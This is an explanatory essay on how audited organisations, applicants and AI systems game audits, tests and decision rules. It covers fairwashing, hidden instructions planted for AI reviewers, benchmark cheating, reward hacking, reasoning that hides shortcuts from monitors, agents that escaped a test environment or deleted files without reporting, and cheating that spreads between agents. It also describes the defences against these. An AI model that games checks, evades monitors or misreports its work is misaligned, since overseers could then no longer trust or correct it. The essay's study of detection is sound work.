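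The study, published in March 2014, showed a discrepancy but not its cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems. They also sent out a software update that recognised tests more reliably, and told regulators that it was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. The company agreed to plead guilty in January 2017. Its settlement required road tests with the same type of portable equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already added screening for software that recognises tests to its own checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

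An audit certifies only what the audited organisation showed the auditor. Employers in New York could publish a misleading bias audit without cheating, but an organisation that can tell when it is being audited can also deliberately produce a good result.

### The audit as a game

Researchers study this kind of manipulation as a game between an auditor and an auditee. Suppose a regulator audits a lender:

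1. The regulator sends loan applications through an interface that the lender built for audits.
2. The lender answers them with either its real model or a fairer substitute.
3. The regulator calculates approval rates from the answers and passes or fails the lender.
4. Customers continue to get decisions from the real model.

The lender can pass the audit by falsifying only a few answers. Suppose its real model approves 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and the regulator sends 200 applications from each. If the lender answered honestly, it would approve 100 men and 60 women, an impact ratio (the women's approval rate divided by the men's) of 0.6. If the regulator requires 0.8, the lender can pass by reporting 20 of the women's refusals as approvals, which is 5 per cent of all the answers.

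Some regulators limit the difference between the two rates instead. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the minimum number of false answers for that case:

false answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In this audit, the organisation needs 20 false answers to hide 10 percentage points. It would need only four if the regulator had sent applications from 360 men and 40 women, so an unbalanced audit is easier to manipulate.

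Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that a regulator with access only to the audit interface cannot detect the substitution. An honest lender that approves 40 per cent of women could have sent the same 400 answers, so no calculation on those answers can distinguish it from the dishonest lender. Sending 4,000 applications would not help, because the dishonest lender could falsify more answers.

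The proof assumes that the lender recognises the audit and knows what the regulator will calculate. It also assumes that the regulator has no other evidence about how the lender decides. Each defence against manipulation is meant to make at least one of these assumptions false.

### Checking against decisions given to real customers

The regulator could collect some decisions from real customers, or apply through the public website, and compare these decisions with the audit answers. One contradiction would prove manipulation if both sources used exactly the same information about applicants, but they rarely do. For example, the website may not ask for an applicant's sex, so the regulator has to guess it from the first name and will sometimes be wrong.

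Let a be the accuracy with which the second source predicts an honest audit answer, and f the share of the checked answers that are false. Then

chance of a mismatch = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

The first term covers false answers that the second source correctly exposes, and the second term covers honest answers that look false because that source is wrong.

The lender in the example falsified 5 per cent of its answers. If the second source is 95 per cent accurate, the chance of a mismatch is 9.5 per cent for this lender and 5 per cent for an honest one. In 200 checks, that means 19 mismatches on average instead of 10. The regulator can set an alarm at a level that an honest lender would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time:

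| Accuracy of the second source | Average mismatches, honest lender | Average mismatches, dishonest lender | Alarm if more than | Chance of catching the dishonest lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 11.8 | 5 | 98% |
| 95% | 10 | 19 | 15 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 28 | 27 | 53% |

More checks can make up for a less accurate source. With 1,000 checks instead of 200, an auditor using a source that is 90 per cent accurate would catch the lender about 98 per cent of the time. If the source is only 50 per cent accurate, half of all checks produce a mismatch whether or not the lender cheats, so adding more checks does not help.

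The regulator must not rely on the lender to say how accurate the source is. If the lender persuades the regulator that the 95 per cent source is only 90.5 per cent accurate, the regulator will expect 19 mismatches even from an honest lender, and so cannot tell the manipulation from ordinary error. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditee that controls the accuracy estimate can always hide manipulation this way. They recommend estimating accuracy from outside sources such as a census.

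They tested the method on census income data with a simulated dishonest platform. They report a 70 per cent chance of detecting the cheating with 127 checks and a source that was 94.2 per cent accurate, but their formula gives almost 100 per cent for the same inputs. A regulator would therefore be wise to test the method on simulated cheating before using the formula to decide how many checks to make.

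Comparisons of this kind have found discrepancies, such as the differences Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite between TikTok's interface for researchers and its public service during the 2024 European elections. Such differences do not prove deception, since a research interface can be faulty. The method also assumes that the company cannot recognise the auditor among its customers. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by varying their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users.

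### Answers that the auditor already knows

A regulator that cannot get the decisions made about customers may still know roughly what a good model should output. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that has a set of cases with known correct answers and flags a company whose model gets too many of them wrong.

The regulator has to keep this set private. A company that knows what is in the set can choose answers that are accurate enough to look honest and equal enough between groups to look fair. If the regulator uses a public dataset, the company can always pass.

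Companies can still cheat when the audit uses a private set of cases, because they can pass off false answers as ordinary model errors. In simulated audits using US census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases removed the hidden difference in only one of the four set-ups, recognising whether someone was smiling, which models do accurately enough for false answers to be noticeable.

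The method assumes that an honest company's answers would be close to the regulator's, so a lender with unusual but legitimate criteria might look dishonest. The method also fails if the regulator's own cases show no difference between groups, because manipulated answers then match what the regulator expects. However, the simulated company saw all the questions at once and knew they came from an auditor, and real companies may not have these advantages.

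Another use of known answers is to mix a few check questions into the audit. If the auditee has falsified m of n answers and the auditor includes k check questions, Godinot and colleagues give the

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the auditee cannot tell a check question from the others. With 20 false answers in 400, 20 perfectly disguised check questions catch the lender 64 per cent of the time, and 60 catch it 95 per cent of the time. If the lender can recognise half of them, 20 check questions catch it only 40 per cent of the time.

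The regulator can make cheating harder by hiding which answers it will use. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the lender might have to answer 4,000 applications although the regulator will use only 400. The lender first sends a digest that commits it to its answers. The regulator then fetches the 400 answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Since the lender doesn't know which answers the regulator will use, it has to falsify about 200 instead of 20, and probably more to be safe.

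The lender still knows that all 4,000 applications belong to an audit, so it could answer every one with a substitute model. The protocol therefore depends on check questions whose genuine answers come from elsewhere, such as from the lender's public service. The regulator also needs legal power to make the lender take part.

### Models that can fit the audit and change everything else

A company can also answer honestly with a fair model and replace it after the audit. The regulator can repeat its questions, so the new model has to answer them the same way. How much its other answers can change depends on the model's capacity, meaning the range of answer patterns that a type of model can fit.

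Suppose a lender has to use a single income threshold for everyone. If it refuses an applicant earning £29,000 and approves one earning £30,000, the regulator can work out nearly all of its other decisions. A lender using a large neural network could instead keep the same decisions for the 400 audited applicants and treat everyone else differently. Among 10,000 applicants, half men and half women, it could then approve all the remaining men and refuse all the remaining women, a difference of 96 percentage points in approval rates. No lender would want such a model, but the audit would also miss many less extreme changes.

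*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects against a later switch of models better than random sampling. With a simpler model, an auditor can choose the questions whose answers reveal most about the other cases. In experiments on common types of model, those with higher capacity were also easier to manipulate. A random sample can still measure the model in use on the day of the audit, but it gives little information about a replacement.

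One defence is to keep auditing, with new questions and at unpredictable times. If a lender uses the unfair model on 40 per cent of days, five checks on randomly chosen days have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one day when the unfair model is in use (1 − 0.6⁵). This assumes that the lender can't recognise the checks and switch models in time. Regulators often have to announce audits in advance, which gives the lender time to switch. Systems also change for ordinary reasons. The 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cites a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study, but this difference does not show that anyone intended to mislead the researchers.

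Repeated audits can also help detect a dishonest auditor. An auditor that colludes with a company might report better answers than the model gave. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes using several auditors over many rounds and comparing each one's new results with its own past results. This avoids penalising an honest auditor whose unusual questions produce different results from the others. However, the method might miss an auditor that colluded from the start, because its past results could be false but consistent.

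The company can also publish a cryptographic commitment to its model before it sees the auditor's questions, and prove that its decisions about customers come from the same model, for example with a zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware. The auditor could then detect a switch to a different model.

Committing to a fingerprint of its software would not have exposed Volkswagen, because each car ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and the fingerprint would have matched in both places. To catch a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, an auditor has to make the test indistinguishable from normal use or examine the software itself.

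### Samples that only look representative

In some audits, the company hands over a sample of its past decisions. It can then manipulate the result without changing a single record.

Suppose the lender has decided on 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and has again approved 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. It gives the auditor a sample of 500 applications from each group, but replaces 50 refused women with 50 women whom it approved. The women's approval rate in the sample rises to 40 per cent and the impact ratio to 0.8. Every record is genuine, and the sample has the right numbers of men and women.

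A supervisor with access to all 10,000 records could detect this, because a random sample of 500 women would contain that many approvals less than one time in 100,000. But in a sample of only 50 women, the lender would need 20 approvals instead of the expected 15. That would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, too often to prove anything.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested more sophisticated versions of this trick on seven standard datasets. They simulated a company that knew which seven statistical tests the supervisor would use. The company generated many samples and kept the one with the highest impact ratio that passed all seven. The table shows five of the datasets:

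| Dataset | True impact ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud (artificial data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income (older census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

Doubling the sample made cheating harder in every case. The fraud data had a very low starting ratio but were still easy to manipulate, because only about 1 per cent of people had the outcome in question and the company had to change few records. Combining tests also helped, since methods designed to pass one test often failed another. The tests usually caught simulated methods that altered or invented people's details.

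Lafargue and colleagues recommend that the auditor, not the company, draw the sample where possible. Larger samples and better tests then matter less. A supervisor who can see every record can calculate the true ratio directly. If the company commits to its complete list of applicants before the auditor draws a random sample, it cannot tailor the list to the draw. It could still leave people out beforehand, so the auditor would need outside evidence of who had applied, such as confirmation emails that applicants had kept.

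### Better safety scores with the same harm

A company can also improve the number that a regulator watches. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), described how Meta did this in Japan, where regulators were searching its public Ad Library for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people used to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found.

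According to the documents, the aim was to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams. By the end of the effort, staff went four days without finding a scam ad through these searches. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta made similar keyword lists for other countries.

Meta's spokesperson replied that the company removed the ads from its platforms, not only from the library, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The deletions protected some people. But if a platform carries 1,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 100, deleting those 100 lowers the regulators' count to zero while the true number falls by only 10 per cent. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping their search terms secret and changing them, or by sampling the ads that ordinary users see.

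*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows in a simulation how a platform can get a better safety score without removing any harmful content. Suppose a regulator uses software that scores each post from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) and limits the average score of the posts a platform recommends. The same harmful message can get a very different score with another wording, caption or thumbnail.

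The invented platform has four harmless posts and three harmful ones. Each harmful post has an original version that scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and an altered version that is just as harmful but scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The platform chooses whatever mix gets the most engagement within the regulator's limit. At a limit of 0.10, it recommends only one altered harmful post, so the platform passes the audit even though users see only harmful content.

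The proposed repair is to group versions with the same meaning and give each one the highest score in its group. An altered version then scores as badly as the original:

| Highest permitted average score | Harmful share of recommendations, separate scores | Harmful share, highest score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The repair also guarantees the regulator an upper limit on the harmful share of recommendations. If every harmful group has a top score of at least s, that share cannot exceed the average score divided by s. Here s is 0.85, so an average score of 0.20 means at most 23.5 per cent of recommendations are harmful, whatever mix the platform chooses.

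The guarantee depends on the scoring software recognising at least one version of every harmful message. If it gives every version of one message a score of 0.05 or less, the limit becomes at least 0.20/0.05, or 400 per cent, which rules nothing out. The regulator also has to group the versions correctly, and the platform must not be able to invent new ones outside the groups. High average agreement among the people who check the groups is not enough, because the platform can choose to recommend the few posts they got wrong. Burnat and Davidson tested the repair only on artificial data and do not claim it is ready for real platforms.

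### Access to the model's inner workings

Auditors could detect some substituted answers by examining the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much this helps by training 1,500 small models and simulating a developer who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input. A lender could do this by secretly processing a woman's application as if it were a man's.

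An answer of "approve" looks normal whether or not the organisation is manipulating the audit, but in a manipulated audit the calculations behind it come from the wrong application. Access to these calculations was decisive in detecting the manipulation, and the calculations closest to the input helped most. For estimating the gap between two groups' results, more questions and more computing power helped more than access to the calculations. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets could therefore offer an auditor extra questions instead of access, but these would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects manipulation.

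The results come from a favourable setting. The researchers trained their detector on examples they knew to be honest or manipulated, which a real auditor may not have. The auditor must also have access to the model that serves customers. If the company provided a substitute model instead, the substitute's calculations would match its own answers perfectly.

Outside investigators seldom get this much access. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. These limits left the investigators with little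 means of finding out whether OpenAI had hidden anything, though they are not evidence that it had.

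## Decisions and tests gamed by those being judged

An organisation that knows an auditor's questions can prepare its answers, and job applicants, claimants and authors can likewise prepare for an organisation's decision procedure. Repeatable decisions make this easier. If an employer's model always gives the same verdict on the same CV, an applicant with a copy of the model can reword the CV until it passes, then submit that version knowing it will pass again.

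If a share p of the possible rewordings pass, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 98 per cent. If each attempt costs a penny, all 200 cost £2, and they do not make the applicant any better at the job.

A judge whose verdicts vary is harder to rehearse against, because a version that passed in rehearsal may fail when it is submitted. A judge that accepted 2 per cent of CVs at random would be impossible to game, since an applicant who rehearsed 200 times would still have only a 2 per cent chance of acceptance. It would also be useless, so adding noise is a poor defence. Deterministic serving makes replay a strong test for auditors, but it also makes rehearsal more reliable.

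### Rehearsal and bribery

Nobody can test 200 versions of the same CV on a hiring panel. People prepare for human judges with practice interviews and mock trials, but the stand-ins may react differently from the real interviewers or jurors.

Outsiders can also bribe or lobby a panel's members, and some members may have a stake in the result. Hall's article for a16z crypto gives the example of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has happened, and critics have complained of secrecy, potential conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes.

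Hall argues that a language model would be harder to corrupt, because planting stories in its sources or tampering with its training data costs more than a bribe and is less certain to work. This comparison leaves out that traders know the model and prompt in advance, so someone who plans to plant a story can first test in private which wording changes the verdict. They would still have to get the story published, which is difficult in a major newspaper but easier on a small website.

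Bribery requires an accomplice, who may talk, and the briber usually has to pay again for the next case. Someone who instead tests different wordings against an automated system on a private computer leaves no witnesses, and anyone who learns of a successful wording can copy it. If many people do, however, the organisation may notice the same odd phrases across submissions and discover the trick.

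### Improving and only looking better

*Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of how people change what they submit in response to a decision rule. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set it out in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to certain features, such as a test score.
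2. Contestant knows the rule and what each change of features would cost, and makes a change if acceptance is worth more than the cost.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed features. It does well if its verdicts match what the original, unchanged people deserved.

*Strategic Classification*, a set of course slides by de Castro and Patel (2026), illustrates the problem through the example of a school that admits applicants who own many books, because book ownership is correlated with academic success. Applicants respond by buying books.

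Jury can allow for this behaviour when it chooses the rule. Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 60 without coaching, and every applicant is willing to pay for coaching that adds up to 10 points but teaches nothing useful. A pass mark of 60 would admit applicants with real scores as low as 50. A pass mark of 70 admits exactly the qualified applicants if everyone gets the full 10 points. But even an applicant with a real score of 65 now has to buy coaching to pass. If some applicants can afford only enough coaching for 5 points, those with real scores from 60 to 64 fail despite being qualified.

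Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what a change causes. Practising programming raises an applicant's score on a programming test and also makes them a better programmer. If a rule rewards owning programming books, an applicant can raise their score by buying books they never read, without becoming a better programmer. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that institutions should use features that affect the outcome itself, so that their rules stay accurate after people respond and changes that help the applicant also help the institution. These features can be hard to identify, because records of past students may show that book owners did well but not why.

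Some people may gain more from gaming a test than from improving, even when real improvement is possible. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can choose between costly improvement that is sure to work and cheap manipulation that may fail. Those just below the threshold choose manipulation. For example, if a job is worth £10,000 to an applicant and a course that guarantees it costs £4,000, taking the course is worth £6,000. Padding the CV costs £500 and works with probability q, so it is worth £10,000 × q − £500. Padding is better if q is above 65 per cent, which is more likely for someone who needs only a small boost. If the employer paid half the cost of the course, padding would be better only if q were above 85 per cent, so more applicants would choose to learn.

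### Text aimed at an AI judge

An AI judge has to read text written by the people it is judging, who can include instructions to the judge. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, that contained instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, hidden so that human readers would not normally see them. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by handing the work to an AI. But an instruction to give a positive review also benefits the author if nobody notices it.

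In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same irrelevant answer to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers. It achieved a win rate of 86.5 per cent after the test's adjustment for length. The text exploited the way the judge received the answers, so a person reading it would have seen at once that it was worthless.

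That judge is now old, and developers have since trained models to assess instructions inside a document rather than follow them. Software can also remove text that a human reader would not see, which stops hidden instructions. Visible wording can still sway the model, though this may be legitimate when the wording makes a good argument. The security company Gray Swan still tests new models for resistance to planted instructions.

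An average success rate for such attacks can understate the risk, because attackers can rehearse. If a model resists 99 per cent of manipulated texts, an attacker who can privately try 200 different ones still has an 87 per cent chance of finding one that works. Tests of how well a judge holds up against determined applicants should therefore let the attackers practise.

### AI systems that learn to pass the test

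AI systems also take tests, and they can practise far more than any applicant. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include at least one that does, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found AI-written proofs that relied on a bug in Lean, and recommended using the strictest available checking during training as well as in the final test.

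Models may exploit a test after training as well. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In the same month, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most did not admit it when asked.

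Developers might try to stop this by penalising models that write about taking shortcuts. To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Three things changed during training:

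- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a similar run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

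By December 2026, AI models differed widely in how often they cheated in Gray Swan's test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

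The low rates show that frequent cheating is not inevitable. But they apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a public ranking gives developers a reason to train for those scenarios in particular.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing one agent at a time can also miss cheating that arises in groups. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

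In some experiments the agents could see a record of their teammates' work. These figures come from several experiments, so they are only roughly comparable:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

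The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how it worked. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat spreads because it supplies a method and because acceptance looks like permission. Telling agents in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68, even though they had no example to copy.

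In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

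Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

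A similar case arose, without a planted cheat, among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a weakness in the grading software, and that the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found fake proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not remove a fake.

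An auditor who tested Vaid's agents individually would have found little cheating, but the same models with the same rules cheated nearly every time in a team. An audit of agents that will work together therefore has to include their shared record.

### What each defence costs

Defences against rehearsal withhold something from the person who wants to cheat, and honest applicants and auditors may need the same thing. The table shows how well some of them work for the applicant at the start of this section. It assumes that 2 per cent of rewordings pass any one judge:

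| Arrangement | Chance that the applicant gets through |
|---|---|
| One fixed judge, 200 private attempts | 98% |
| One fixed judge, 5 attempts | 10% |
| Two judges with unrelated weaknesses, both must accept, 200 attempts | 8% |
| Two judges that share half their weaknesses, both must accept, 200 attempts | 87% |
| One of five judges with unrelated weaknesses, drawn after submission, 200 attempts on one of them | 21% |

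*Limiting attempts* works only if the organisation controls access to the judge. If each applicant is allowed five attempts, forty applicants who share their results have 200. An open model and a published prompt let any outsider replay a decision, but they also allow unlimited attempts. An employer could publish a commitment to its prompt before the deadline and reveal the prompt afterwards. That would suit a single round of hiring, but traders in a prediction market want to read the prompt before they bet. A limit also hinders auditors, who may need to run many altered versions of one file. The organisation can give them separate access, but applicants then have to trust the auditors instead of testing the system themselves.

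Using several judges helps much less if they share weaknesses, and language models from different companies share many errors. Drawing a judge at random also brings back some noise, since two applicants with identical CVs may get different judges, but applicants can at least check the draw, as in a public lottery.

Secret test cases prevent people and AI systems from preparing for the exact questions, but they also prevent outsiders from finding faulty questions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues could expose faulty problems in five collections of Lean tests because those collections were public. A compromise is to commit to the cases in advance, use them once and then publish them. This takes more work, because somebody has to write new cases for every round.

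*Random human review* can catch tricks that fool a model but not a person. If people review 10 per cent of accepted job applications and recognise 80 per cent of the gamed ones they see, a cheat has an 8 per cent chance of being caught. Someone who weighs only gains and losses will still cheat unless the penalty is more than 11.5 times the gain (0.92/0.08). Losing the job offer alone is no penalty for a person who would not have got it without cheating.

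False accusations are more serious when penalties are heavy. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 reviewed applicants cheated, and reviewers catch 16 of them but also wrongly accuse 2 per cent of the honest applicants, or about 20 people. More than half of those accused would then be honest. The accused need to see the evidence to defend themselves, but disclosing it also shows future cheats what reviewers look for.

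### When secrecy backfires

Keeping the rule secret to prevent gaming can make decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that an organisation with a secret rule does not know what applicants think the rule is. In the coaching example, the college raised its pass mark to 70 on the assumption that qualified applicants would buy 10 points' worth of coaching. If it kept the new mark secret and applicants still believed it was 60, a qualified applicant with a real score of 65 would see no need for coaching and would fail.

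Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who know only an organisation's past rules, such as the cut-off scores that universities publish each year. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules. In the worst case, the organisation makes many times more mistakes than if it published its current rule. The multiple can be as large as the number of different profiles that applicants can disguise as the same profile.

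An organisation can learn more from its errors when its rule is public. People who cannot pass then have no reason to change anything, so the organisation sees them as they are. When the rule is hidden, they may guess it wrongly and change their applications to fit the guess. If different kinds of applicant end up looking the same, the organisation cannot tell which kind it misjudged. Shao and colleagues prove this only for the worst case and for organisations that update their rule without randomness, so their result does not show that secrecy usually fails.

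Disclosing part of a decision rule may work better than disclosing all of it or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that an organisation can sometimes make more accurate decisions by releasing some true information about its rule, enough to help qualified people pass but not unqualified people. For example, an employer could tell applicants that they will have to find errors in a spreadsheet, but not show them the spreadsheet until the test. Applicants who prepare by learning to find errors are then learning a skill the employer wants.
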